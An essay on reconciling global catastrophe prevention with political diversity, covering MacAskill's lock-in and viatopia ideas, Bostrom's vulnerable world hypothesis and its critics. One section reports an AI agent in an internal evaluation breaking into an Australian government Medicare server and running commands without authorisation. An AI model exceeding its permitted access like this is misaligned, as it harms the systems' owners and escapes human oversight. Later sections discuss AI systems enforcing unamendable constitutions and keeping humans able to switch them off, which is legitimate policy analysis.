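# Preventing global catastrophe while preserving political diversity: the conflict in global governance in the age of AI

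## The two aims and why they conflict

Global governance is the body of treaties, organisations and shared rules through which states deal with problems that none can solve alone. Some of these problems threaten civilisation as a whole, such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war and artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control. People who study these threats with the distant future in mind tend to want governments to cooperate closely enough to make such a disaster very unlikely, while leaving room for societies with different constitutions, laws and moral outlooks. These two aims can conflict, because an institution with enough power to prevent every such disaster might also be able to make all societies alike.

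Fear of a global power is much older than AI. Immanuel Kant, writing in 1795, preferred a federation of free states to a universal monarchy, which he expected to become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) recounts. The modern version adds two claims about technology. A small group may soon be able to do damage that once took an army, and a regime with advanced AI might never have to end. Much of this version comes from William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Put in order, and with the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs:

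1. Some technologies could destroy or cripple civilisation, and people could use them from anywhere on Earth.
2. Preventing this everywhere, and for a very long time, takes cooperation that binds every state, including unwilling ones.
3. Power of that kind could also settle which values and institutions survive.
4. Nobody now knows which of them deserve to survive.
5. So cooperation should be strong on catastrophe and weak on everything else.

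The conclusion also requires the premise that global authority can stay strong in one field and weak in all others. Otherwise we must choose between safety and political diversity, and someone who puts enough weight on survival might accept a strong world government despite the loss of diversity.

Prevention also may not require cooperation that binds everyone, as one of MacAskill's own examples suggests. In an August 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit he co-founded, he described lamps that emit far-UVC, a narrow band of ultraviolet light that might sterilise the air in a room. If manufacturers put them in light bulbs everywhere, they could in principle stop any pandemic, whoever started it. A world with such defences would need less policing. But the technology was at a very early stage when he spoke, and it would not protect against nuclear war.

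The claim that nobody knows which values are right also has a serious rival. People may converge on moral truths as they do on truths in chemistry, so that a civilisation ten thousand years from now gets ethics right almost regardless of where it started. MacAskill himself raised this as one of the best arguments against his view, but gave it less weight than some of his colleagues do. He thought convergence might require a long period without catastrophes or a race for control, and rulers willing to doubt themselves. He could not name anyone who had gained power and then hired advisers to change their own ideology.

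### Catastrophe, lock-in and diversity

A global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that does serious damage to human well-being across the world. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would count, even though the survivors could rebuild. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction, for example from a pathogen that killed everyone, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

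MacAskill drew this distinction for 80,000 Hours by discussing the American judge Richard Posner, whose book *Catastrophe* (2004) dealt with disasters that might kill 10% or 90% of the population. Posner discounted the welfare of future people by roughly 2% a year, so he did not treat extinction as a special case. At that rate, a harm three centuries away counts for about a four-hundredth of the same harm today, and a tyranny that lasted forever would count as hardly worse than one that lasted three hundred years. Fear of a permanent tyranny therefore depends on giving real weight to people in the distant future, while fear of a pandemic depends on this much less, if at all.

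Lock-in is an event after which certain values, institutions or distributions of power become effectively permanent. MacAskill's example is ancient Rome, where a tenth of the population owned slaves and crowds enjoyed watching people die. If an emperor like Caligula had acquired artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, he might have preserved slavery indefinitely. MacAskill thinks present-day values are better than Roman ones but still very far from the best, so he would not want even well-meaning people today to lock in theirs.

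A bad lock-in also fits the definition of an existential catastrophe, since it would destroy most of humanity's potential while leaving people alive. Even someone who cares only about existential risk therefore has to consider the danger that a global authority could lead to permanent misrule, as well as the danger of extinction.

Competition between states might itself be a form of lock-in, with no central power needed. *Are competing nation states already in lock-in*, a question posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out this case without necessarily endorsing it. States compete for resources and military strength, and a state that drops out risks conquest, so they all keep competing however much they lose by it. On this account, the world already has a permanent arrangement, and a world government might be the way out. The argument is good on structure but weaker on values, because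 competing states have changed their values a great deal within the same structure, for example by abolishing slavery and extending the vote. Still, it shows that leaving states alone is also a choice with lasting effects.

Political diversity means that societies with different constitutions, laws and moral outlooks coexist and can change and learn from one another. The campaign against slavery is an example of what this diversity makes possible. Abolitionism grew strong in Britain, but in the Netherlands, whose economy was comparably modern, almost no one signed petitions against slavery. If a single government with Dutch opinions had ruled both countries, the campaign might never have started.

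### Treaty regime, narrow authority, world state, singleton

Arguments about global government often go wrong because people use one phrase for four different arrangements.

A treaty regime is a set of rules that states accept one by one and carry out themselves. The standard example of success is the ban on chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer, which worked without a world police force. But treaties bind only the states that join, and most let members leave. If a few states had kept using chlorofluorocarbons, the ozone layer would have recovered more slowly, whereas a single state that failed to control a pathogen capable of killing billions might be enough to cause a catastrophe. According to the argument, preventing this requires something more binding than a treaty.

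The next possibility is a world authority with a narrow mandate, meaning a body that can bind all states on one listed task and leaves everything else to them. An example would be an inspectorate that could close any laboratory in the world that made pandemic pathogens, but had no say over taxes, schools or religion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a precursor, the Abbé de Saint-Pierre's plan of 1713. European princes would form a perpetual alliance, a permanent congress would judge their disputes, and all of them would take up arms against any prince who defied it. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought the plan perfectly rational, but he also thought that only a revolution could bring it about, and that the revolution might do more harm at once than the alliance would prevent for ages.

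A world state is a single government over all of humanity, with general powers and a monopoly on legitimate force. Dante wanted one ruled by a universal monarch, and the French revolutionary Anacharsis Cloots wanted a world republic. Kant directed his warning about despotism at monarchy. A world republic remained his ultimate ideal, but he settled for a federation because he thought the republic was out of reach.

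The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "singleton" in 2006 as a world order with one highest decision-making agency that has effective control over its domain and can permanently prevent internal and external threats to its supremacy. The term can overlap with any of the other three. A singleton could be a democracy, a tyranny, a dominant AI, or a strong set of global norms with effective enforcement. Bostrom allows that it might limit itself to upholding a few treaty rules.

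So even a modest inspectorate is a singleton if nobody could ever overthrow it, and a world state is not one if rebels could, however broad its formal powers. Permanence would make the inspectorate's mistakes irreversible even if its mandate were narrow. Yet preventing catastrophe seems to require permanence. Anyone able to overthrow the inspectorate could then build whatever it had forbidden, so a body that must prevent catastrophe for centuries has a reason to make itself impossible to overthrow. The two aims therefore conflict most directly over permanence, even in designs that nobody would call a world government.

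### From *What We Owe the Future* to viatopia

MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (August 2022) treats both extinction and lock-in as dangers and favours a morally exploratory world, in which better moral views can win out over time. He states the conflict most compactly in an interview about the book, the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Will MacAskill*. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked whether it was good that policymakers around the world now agree so easily. MacAskill called global integration "double-sided" because it had made the chlorofluorocarbon ban possible but could also draw everyone into a monoculture, losing whatever value lay in the alternatives.

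His proposed solution drew on the example of a liberal constitution, which binds a whole country to certain laws but still lets people live and think in very different ways. The world could likewise have very strong treaties on a few global public goods, such as preventing the next generation of weapons of mass destruction, without a government that imposes one vision of how to live.

Patel replied that federated bodies tend to gather power at the centre regardless of their constitutions, and cited the United States and the European Union. MacAskill granted that this could be a worry, depending on the body's culture, but said that a liberal culture that encouraged moral change might make it harmless. This answer is weak because a limited mandate is meant to keep an institution safe even when the culture at its centre turns out badly. If the institution is harmless only while its officials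 stay liberal, it has not really been limited. The United Nations and the European Union are the obvious places to look for evidence on whether such limits hold.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, MacAskill gave a loose estimate of about 10% for the chance that one ideology would gain lasting control this century. In Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022), he said that a world government might plausibly appear within the lifetimes of people now alive. He added that whoever wrote its constitution would have enormous influence, and that the American one had taken about four months. He suggested that a few lawyers might start work on the problem early.

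His emphasis later moved further towards the quality of the future. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) set aside the prevailing concern with avoiding extinction and AI takeover and asked how to improve the futures in which humanity survives. In January 2026 he published an essay on what he calls viatopia, an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future without having chosen one. He also published "AGI and World Government" with Rose Hadshar that month, according to *Articles by William MacAskill*, a list kept by Forethought, the research nonprofit where he works.

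Viatopia is a waystation towards a "near-best" future, which MacAskill defined in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours as one at least 90% as good as the best available. He compared humanity to an adventurer lost in the wilderness, who could guess at a path, deal with each shortage as it came, or climb to higher ground and look around, which corresponds to viatopia. Guessing at a path corresponds to utopianism, which picks an ideal society and heads for it. MacAskill rejects this because past utopias so often look dreadful to later generations. Dealing with shortages corresponds to piecemeal reform, which Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering" and which fixes the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill has more sympathy for this approach, but he thinks it gives no way to set priorities when many huge problems arrive together. A piecemeal reformer would have no basis for deciding,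 for example, whether to speed up AI for the sake of cures or slow it down for the sake of safety.

The essay borrows John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill proposes an equivalent for societies, and his provisional list includes material abundance, scientific and technological capability, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade, and very low levels of catastrophic risk. He adds conditions that help a society steer, such as keeping a wide variety of futures possible and letting better arguments win out over time. The list contains both aims of the original argument. It also contains their conflict, because his final condition is enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the viatopian structures, which is itself a small lock-in meant to prevent a larger one.

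In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin asked MacAskill whether the notion was vacuous, since it seems to mean only that reaching a good future requires first reaching a place from which good futures are likely. MacAskill conceded that it was not the most substantive idea, but defended it as a framework for organising thought that also takes a position in an old debate about utopias.

A more serious worry is that people may be no better at describing a waystation than at describing a utopia. This worry applies more to institutions than to broad goals. Hardly anyone disputes that a low risk of catastrophe is worth having, and it takes no theory of the ideal society to see why. But one government might see a global inspectorate with the right to enter any laboratory as progress while another sees it as conquest, and the people who drafted it could build in errors that they had no means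 of seeing. MacAskill's own favourite example, the American constitution, is also a warning. He admires it for lasting, but he recalls a proposed amendment that would have protected slavery, which would have been horrible had it stuck.

Even a mandate limited to preventing catastrophe requires somebody to decide what counts as one. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field that studies human extinction, asks how researchers can make room for diverse human preferences and visions of the future, and how they can keep their own assumptions out of risk analyses that affect people who do not share them. A pathogen that kills everyone would clearly count, but people who disagree about what humanity could become will also disagree about when there has been a "permanent loss of humanity's potential". An authority with power over existential risk in that wider sense would have to take a side.

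## Why catastrophic risk would have to fall close to zero

A small annual risk adds up if it never goes away. Suppose the chance of human extinction is r every year, independent of other years. The chance of surviving t years is then (1 − r)^t. At 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 37% chance of lasting another 1,000 years. At 0.001% a year, it has about a 99% chance.

| Chance of extinction per year | Chance of surviving 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
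|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

How low the risk has to go depends on how far ahead we look. Cutting it from 0.01% to 0.001% a year barely changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the next century, but over 10,000 years it raises that chance from 37% to 90%. So the demand for a risk close to zero comes mostly from people who want civilisation to last for millennia. It also applies mainly to extinction and to collapse without recovery, because those can happen only once, while civilisation could recover from many smaller disasters.

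### The time of perils

The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century at one in six. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025), a working paper for Sweden's Institute for Futures Studies, calculates that if the risk stayed the same every century, the chance of such a catastrophe within 1,000 years would be 84%. Safety work today would then achieve less than it seems to, because a later catastrophe would probably happen anyway.

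A simple model shows how much less. It counts every century that humanity survives as equally valuable and assumes a constant risk of one in six per century. Humanity would then survive five more centuries on average. Removing this century's risk completely, while leaving all later risk unchanged, would raise the average to six, a gain of one century. If the risk instead fell to 0.001% a year after this century, removing this century's risk would add about 167 centuries on average, because humanity could expect roughly a thousand more centuries if it survived this one.

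The belief that risk will fall like this is called the time of perils hypothesis. It holds that extinction risk is much higher now than in the past, will stay high for a few centuries, and will then drop permanently to a very low level. The drop could be gradual. If the risk started at one in six per century and halved every century, humanity would have about a 70% chance of surviving indefinitely.

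Jebari and Adler cite a 2023 article in which the philosopher David Thorstad complained that believers in the hypothesis had hardly defended the claim that risk would fall, and tended to offer vague explanations like "increased wisdom". Global governance could explain the fall, and so could better defensive technology. Which it is matters for political diversity. If technology ends the dangerous period, any emergency powers could lapse afterwards. If only a world authority keeps the risk down, the authority has to last as long as the danger does, which brings back the problem of permanence.

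### The urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) makes the best-known argument that the danger will not pass by itself. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We have not drawn a black ball yet, which he attributes to luck, and we cannot put a ball back.

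His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition, which describes the present world, has three parts:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99% of the population strongly opposes what they are doing.
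- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. This threshold is far below extinction. A world could be vulnerable in his sense and still have a good chance of surviving for 10,000 years, so his hypothesis alone does not establish the near-zero target that the survival arithmetic suggests.

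Bostrom describes four ways in which a black ball could cause damage. In his "easy nukes" scenario, he imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Very few people would want to destroy a city, but if billions of people could, hundreds of cities might be destroyed.

In "safe first strike", only powerful states can cause the destruction, but they have strong reasons to do so. During the Cold War, missile submarines were hard to find, so a country that struck first could expect retaliation. If some technology had made them easy to track, each side would have feared that the other was about to strike, and might have struck first. In "worse global warming", huge numbers of people each do slight damage for ordinary reasons such as money and convenience, and the total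 devastates civilisation.

The last possibility is an accident. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that turns the Earth into an exotic form of matter, after careful people had agreed it was worth doing. He considers this accident extremely unlikely, but scientists do misjudge experiments. They predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute.

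### Four remedies, two of them general

The hypothesis leaves four ways out: restrict technology, change people's motives, build extremely effective preventive policing, or build effective global governance.

Bostrom rejects a complete halt to technology because it would require an end to invention almost everywhere and would itself be an existential catastrophe. He instead favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. This can buy time, but it cannot solve the problem if attack keeps its advantage over defence even after technology has matured.

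Changing people's motives does little to reduce the risk from "easy nukes", weapons of mass destruction that individuals or small groups could make. Bostrom estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would use such weapons, might cut this risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows in advance how many such people it would take to cause a catastrophe with a given weapon; it could be one or a million. Halving their number prevents the catastrophe only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of two covers only about a twentieth of the range from one to a million.

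That leaves policing and governance, which he considers general because they do not depend on knowing which black ball is coming. To show what policing might involve, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers step in when it flags something suspicious. At $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of world GDP. But policing by states does not help when the states themselves are the danger, as in a first strike, and a state may refuse to police its own citizens. A world authority would have to deal with both problems. He argues that if one malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions, no state could be allowed to opt out of monitoring, even for the sake of privacy.

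Bostrom concludes that the hypothesis gives a reason to strengthen policing and global governance, but that other reasons could outweigh it. He declines to say where the balance lies, so his conclusion is weaker than the proposal for a global surveillance state that readers sometimes take it to be. He also leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He names several of the opposing reasons, including the danger that a harmful ideology might permanently take over a world government. He suggests starting with partial measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories, closer tracking of biological materials and a stronger biological weapons convention.

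The powers he defends are also fairly narrow. Police would need to suppress only what a very large majority strongly opposes, and global institutions would need to solve only those coordination problems in which failure means devastation. But he adds that one superpower strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else would satisfy the argument equally well. This is a problem for anyone who values political diversity, because the argument requires the capacity to prevent devastation but doesn't require that capacity to be legitimate.

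In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson responded to Bostrom's urn argument by saying he had yet to see any data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. He also worried that reasoning from very unlikely extreme cases leads to bad policy, just as hard cases are said to make bad law. His first point is a fair reply to people who claim that there is already a trend, but it is less damaging to Bostrom, since a black ball could arrive without any trend before it. Without a trend, though, the case for drastic powers rests on a possibility whose probability nobody can estimate, while the powers would have predictable harms.

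Bostrom answers that waiting for evidence could be fatal. International negotiations can take decades and a surveillance system takes years to build, but a dangerous discovery might spread in days. This is a good argument against improvising everything at the last moment. It is a much weaker argument for building the most intrusive system now, because we can also put laboratory controls and agreed emergency procedures in place early.

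### Why separate states may do too little

Everyone on Earth benefits when a state prevents a global catastrophe, but that state pays for it. Suppose a safety measure costs $100 billion and is worth $1 trillion to the world, with everyone gaining equally. Americans make up about 4.2% of the world's population, so they would gain $42 billion. A US government that counted only its own citizens would not pay for the measure alone, even though the total benefit would be ten times the cost.

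On the same numbers, this argument does not apply to China, which has about 17% of the population, would gain $170 billion, and should go ahead by itself. The United States should do so whenever the worldwide benefit is more than about 24 times the cost. If extinction is as bad as most people think, the benefit of many cheap precautions is well above that threshold. When a large state neglects them, the cause is more likely to be short-sightedness or disbelief in the risk than free-riding, and a world government could have both of those problems too.

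Jebari and Adler discuss a related objection from Thorstad. A world government would be responsible for all of humanity, so its incentive to prevent extinction would be about 20 times that of the United States. Thorstad doubted that this would be enough to reassure anyone who thought the risk was high. Jebari and Adler reply that the main benefit would come from states no longer fearing each other, because they would then stop fighting wars and racing to build dangerous weapons. This is a better argument than the one about incentives, since those dangers come from rivalry between states and no single state can remove them by spending more on safety.

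States can also fail because one refuses to cooperate. If any country could release a pathogen by neglecting its laboratories, and each of the United Nations' 193 members had an independent 99% chance of keeping its laboratories safe, the chance that all of them would do so is only about 14%. Good intentions may not prevent such a failure. Bostrom describes a "unilateralist's curse", in which many people share the same goals but each can take a risky step alone, such as publishing a weapon design. With enough people, someone is likely to misjudge the risk and go ahead.

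Some dangers require far more states to cooperate than others. Nine states have nuclear weapons, so an agreement among them could remove most of the danger of nuclear war. The case for binding every state is strongest for technologies that are cheap, easy to hide and able to do global damage from anywhere.

### An AI agent reaches Australia

AI could be one of these technologies, since software crosses borders easily. In June 2026 an AI agent run by the American company OpenAI broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* (2026) reported that the agent was researching medical spending for an internal OpenAI evaluation. The agent lacked the safeguards normally found in public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based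 on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. The agent then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company didn't tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's message. By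 then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

This incident was nowhere near a catastrophe. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). The portal was an old system with a vulnerability that Australia could have fixed. Nobody ordered the intrusion, and nothing suggests that the agent was trying to cause damage. The agent read file names, so the claim that AI agents could devastate civilisation needs a separate argument about what more capable agents could do.

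The breach does support the narrower claim that national control is mismatched with international effects, though on a small scale. Australia had no say in the safeguards on a test in another country, and it depended on the company that had caused the problem to report it. The remedies under discussion are correspondingly modest. Australia accepted 18 recommendations from an official review, one of which was to consider mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Such reporting rules and better-protected websites would have addressed most of what went wrong, and neither requires a world authority.

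### Theories that predict a world system

The world may develop stronger common institutions whether or not anyone designs them to prevent extinction. Jebari and Adler argue that several leading theories of international relations predict this. They define a "world system of governance" as one that would greatly reduce the risk of war between states, settle disputes with an authority its members accept as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier. Such a system could be anything from a close union of sovereign states to a world state.

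The argument starts with realism, the theory that states put security and survival first because no higher power protects them. Nuclear weapons changed what security requires. In 1947 James Burnham argued that they would lead either to the destruction of civilisation or to a world empire with a monopoly on them. Daniel Deudney, a later realist, rejects a single world state and wants institutions that divide control over the weapons between several authorities, so that nobody can use them alone.

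Constructivists think that ideas such as honour and recognition also shape what states do. One of them, Alexander Wendt, argues that people and groups will keep struggling until others recognise them as equals, and that only a world state can make this recognition secure. He guesses that a world state will arrive within about 200 years. Liberals expect trade, international institutions and the spread of democracy to lead to a similar result, a union something like the European Union.

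Jebari and Adler expect such a system to lower extinction risk mainly by ending wars and arms races between great powers. They point to the Soviet biological weapons programme, which could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox and which accidentally released anthrax in 1979. A world system could also make it easier to respond to pandemics and to compel countries to contribute when they would otherwise free-ride on others' efforts.

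The argument gives the time of perils hypothesis a mechanism it badly needed, but the prediction is shaky. The theories disagree about what drives world politics, and some of their leading proponents reject the conclusion. John Mearsheimer argues that institutions reflect the interests of powerful states and that oceans make global domination infeasible. Jebari and Adler reply that oceans are much less of an obstacle with modern technology. That may be right, but it makes conquest by a superpower more plausible, not peaceful union. They also cite the growth of trade from about 25% of world GDP in 1972 to 63% in 2022, but fifty years of growth is weak evidence about the next two hundred.

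Even if the prediction is correct, humanity would have a 31% chance of disaster during the 200 years that Wendt allows, assuming Ord's rate of one in six per century. That rate is about 0.18% a year, and the system would then have to divide it by about 180 to reach 0.001%. Jebari and Adler say that the size of the reduction is hard to predict, and they claim only that the following centuries, and perhaps millennia, would probably be survivable.

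A union of states and a world state would both reduce the risk of extinction, but they differ greatly in what they would mean for political diversity. Deudney's divided control over weapons could work with a narrow mandate, while Burnham's empire probably could not.

### Could a global government add to the danger?

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that a global surveillance state would probably increase existential risk overall. His first evidence is that states caused the events that have come closest to Bostrom's threshold for devastation, and that many of the worst were things governments did to their own people. The Khmer Rouge executed nearly 20% of Cambodia's population, and Tabarrok estimates that the communist governments of China and the Soviet Union together killed more than 100 million people. A global government would end wars between states, at least in name, but it would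 concentrate this power to kill in one place.

He then suggests that such a government would have reason to crush dissent to stay in power. It would also have reason to hold technology back, because economic change creates rivals, as when merchants and industrialists challenged Europe's landowners. But it would want the most dangerous technologies for itself, including nuclear weapons to deter rebels and AI to watch everyone. It might therefore search for black balls while stopping other people from finding defences against them.

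Tabarrok also argues that giving governments more power would not make them use it well. Few countries have a national carbon tax, and most subsidise fossil fuels, though they could stop without anyone's permission. Bad policies persist because organised interests gain from them while the losses are spread thinly across everyone else. A world government would face the same pressures, with more money at stake and less oversight.

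This last argument seems to me a sound criticism of any plan that assumes power will serve its official purpose, and it applies to small authorities as well as large ones. I put less weight on the historical argument by itself.

 

Governments have killed huge numbers of people, but so have wars between them, and Tabarrok does not estimate how many deaths a global government would prevent. One historical example supports him. Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia ended Khmer Rouge rule in 1979, but a global government would have no neighbour to invade it, and people fleeing it would have nowhere to go.

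Tabarrok's account of how a government would cling to power fits a High-tech Panopticon much better than a narrow authority. An inspectorate that visits certain laboratories has no police force to crush dissent and no obvious reason to stop merchants from getting rich. Tabarrok accepts that moderate international policing of risky technologies could bring easy gains, and he notes that agreements and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons. He makes a good case that an all-powerful global government could be an existential risk. Whether it would raise the total risk depends on how dangerous the world would be without it, a question he does not settle.

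### Defence without a central authority

Tabarrok's alternative is to use technology to protect against dangerous technology. Strict surveillance of laboratories might stop a bioterrorist, but so might cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems. He assumes that every civilization-destroying technology has at least one possible antidote, and argues that more people should be inventing, and faster. When many people invent at once, an antidote is more likely to arrive before the danger or together with it, and faster invention shortens any gap between the two.

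Drawing more widely helps little unless people draw a large part of the urn at once. In an urn of 100 balls with one danger and one antidote, the danger comes first half the time if people draw one ball at a time, and about 45% of the time if they draw ten at a time. With five dangers, each with its own antidote, the chance that every antidote comes before its danger is about 3% when people draw one ball at a time. Random progress is therefore a poor defence against anything that kills before we can respond.

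Faster technological progress helps more when there is time to respond. If a new weapon creates a fixed risk each year until someone finds a defence, halving the wait roughly halves the risk. But faster progress also brings the next weapon sooner. A defence such as a vaccine also protects nobody until it is made and distributed, and the factories, hospitals and governments that do this may not speed up as much as research does.

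The assumption that every danger has an antidote is also doubtful. Tabarrok supports it by arguing that beneficial inventions must vastly outnumber black balls, since people have made hundreds of millions of inventions without destroying civilisation. But that does not show that any beneficial invention will counter a particular black ball.

Choosing which technologies to speed up looks more promising than speeding up everything. Bostrom agrees, citing outbreak monitoring and air filtration as examples. Tabarrok worries that governments will choose badly, since a ban on a cheaper way to enrich uranium might stop law-abiding power companies but have little effect on North Korea. Funding defences mostly avoids this problem, because a mistaken grant wastes money but does not block an antidote, as a mistaken ban can.

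Defence also leaves room for political diversity, because a country that installs germ-killing lamps or repairs its government websites is protected even if its neighbours refuse to do the same. One defector no longer undoes everyone else's work, so countries can protect themselves without agreeing on how to live. Some international cooperation would still be necessary, because poor countries would need help to pay for these defences, and a pathogen that spread among them could mutate and threaten everyone else. But helping a country buy equipment is much less intrusive than monitoring its citizens.

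Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for this approach. Bostrom thinks there may be no technology that can protect us from them, and a partial missile defence might even make a first strike more tempting, since the attacker would have less retaliation to fear. Governments would instead have to restrain one another through inspections and verified arsenal reductions, and the monitoring could focus on weapons sites and fissile material without extending to everyone's private life.

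## How a world authority could make one set of values permanent

Every government in history has eventually changed or fallen. Some lost wars, and others fell to revolts, coups or quarrels over who should succeed a dead ruler. Many changed gradually because each generation of citizens and officials wanted something different from the last. A world authority could make its values permanent only if it avoided all of these outcomes indefinitely. Ruling the whole planet would remove the threat of foreign conquest, and technology might remove the other threats.

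### No rival and no refuge

An essay on world government for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that rival societies have been the greatest threat to totalitarian regimes. Rivals can overthrow a regime by force, as the Allies did in Nazi Germany, or make its subjects restless by example, as the West did in the Soviet bloc in the late 1980s. A global regime would face neither danger, and people who hated it could not emigrate. The essay also cites the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that technology could solve the problem of succession by extending rulers' lives and screening their possible successors for loyalty.

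This danger begins when the authority includes every state and can stop any of them from leaving. After that, one bad turn might be enough. Suppose a democratic world government has a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. The chance that this happens within a century is about 63%. (The essay uses the same example but gives 37%, which is the chance that democracy survives.)

Having no rivals would not be enough to make a regime permanent. Portuguese army officers overthrew their country's dictatorship in 1974 without a foreign invasion, while North Korea's has lasted since 1948 next to South Korea, which is now much freer and richer. Member states that kept their own police, courts and armed forces could also act as rivals from within. The Cato Institute essay questions whether such divisions of power would last, because the central governments of the United States, Canada and Australia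 have all gained power over time, and crises make this easier. Even so, it offers a guess that the chance of global totalitarianism in the next century or two would be "far less than 50 percent" if a world government existed.

### Monitoring turned on dissent

The operators of the system that Bostrom imagined, with cameras and microphones on everyone, could use the same recordings to find bomb-makers or dissidents. They would only have to change what the software detected.

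A crisis is the most likely trigger. After an attack that nearly succeeded, officials might start searching for people who sympathise with weapon builders, as well as the builders themselves. They might then search for people who oppose the monitoring, arguing that abolishing it would make the next attack easier. Each step could seem reasonable to well-meaning officials.

Past surveillance states relied on large staffs, a weakness that AI could remove. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff for a population of about 16 million. At that ratio, watching the whole world would take about 45 million people, any of whom might refuse an order or warn a friend. Software could do most of their work. Developers could train it to refuse political searches, but only if whoever controlled the training wanted them to.

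The best protection is to collect less information. An inspectorate that monitors only laboratories and stocks of dangerous materials has little it could use against a newspaper. If an authority recorded everyone, it could split control of the recordings between bodies with opposed interests, or have the software immediately delete whatever had nothing to do with weapons. These safeguards are weaker because the authority could drop them overnight in an emergency, whereas it would need years to install cameras it had never had.

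### AI systems that enforce a constitution

Monitoring protects a regime from its opponents, but its own leaders might still change their minds. Mikhail Gorbachev, for example, was leading the Soviet Union when he began the reforms that helped to end it. Once AI systems can do the work of police, judges and administrators, an authority could prevent such reforms by training the systems to follow a written constitution that nobody has the power to amend.

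Human institutions cannot hold a constitution fixed in this way, because officials die and their successors interpret the text differently. Engineers can copy a digital system exactly, so the judge in the year 3000 could be the same system as the judge in 2100. They could also store copies in many places and have them check one another. Suppose each copy had an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a year, and the majority repaired any corrupted copies at the end of that year. With three copies, the chance of a corrupted majority would be about 0.03% a year. With eleven, it would be less than one in two billion a year.

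Goals could also drift when engineers replaced old systems with better ones. To catch this, the authority could test each new system on many difficult cases and reject it if its decisions differed from the original system's. MacAskill's fear that an emperor like Caligula could have kept slavery going indefinitely depends on the emperor having methods like this.

Using copies of an AI to enforce a set of values has limits. A flaw in the original would be present in every copy, so their errors would not be independent. The drafters would also fail to foresee some cases, such as whether a right that belongs to every "person" also belongs to a digital mind. And developers would first have to know how to give an AI particular values and keep those values from changing. That knowledge would solve a large part of the problem of making advanced AI safe, but it would also make a permanent regime possible.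 Without it, the systems might enforce something that nobody had chosen, perhaps permanently.

Political safeguards would therefore matter even if the technology worked perfectly. People could keep the power to amend the constitution and enough physical control to switch the systems off. But an authority charged with preventing catastrophe would resist these safeguards for the same reason it would try to make itself impossible to overthrow.

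### First claims on space

Almost all the matter and energy that humanity could ever use lies beyond Earth. If whoever reaches these resources first can hold them forever, the first division of space might permanently settle the distribution of power.

Distance is the main reason to think that the first owners of star systems could keep their claims. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away, so an invader would have to carry weapons and supplies that far, while the defenders could draw on the resources of a whole star system. Nobody knows whether defenders would have this advantage, and a weapon not yet invented might reverse it.

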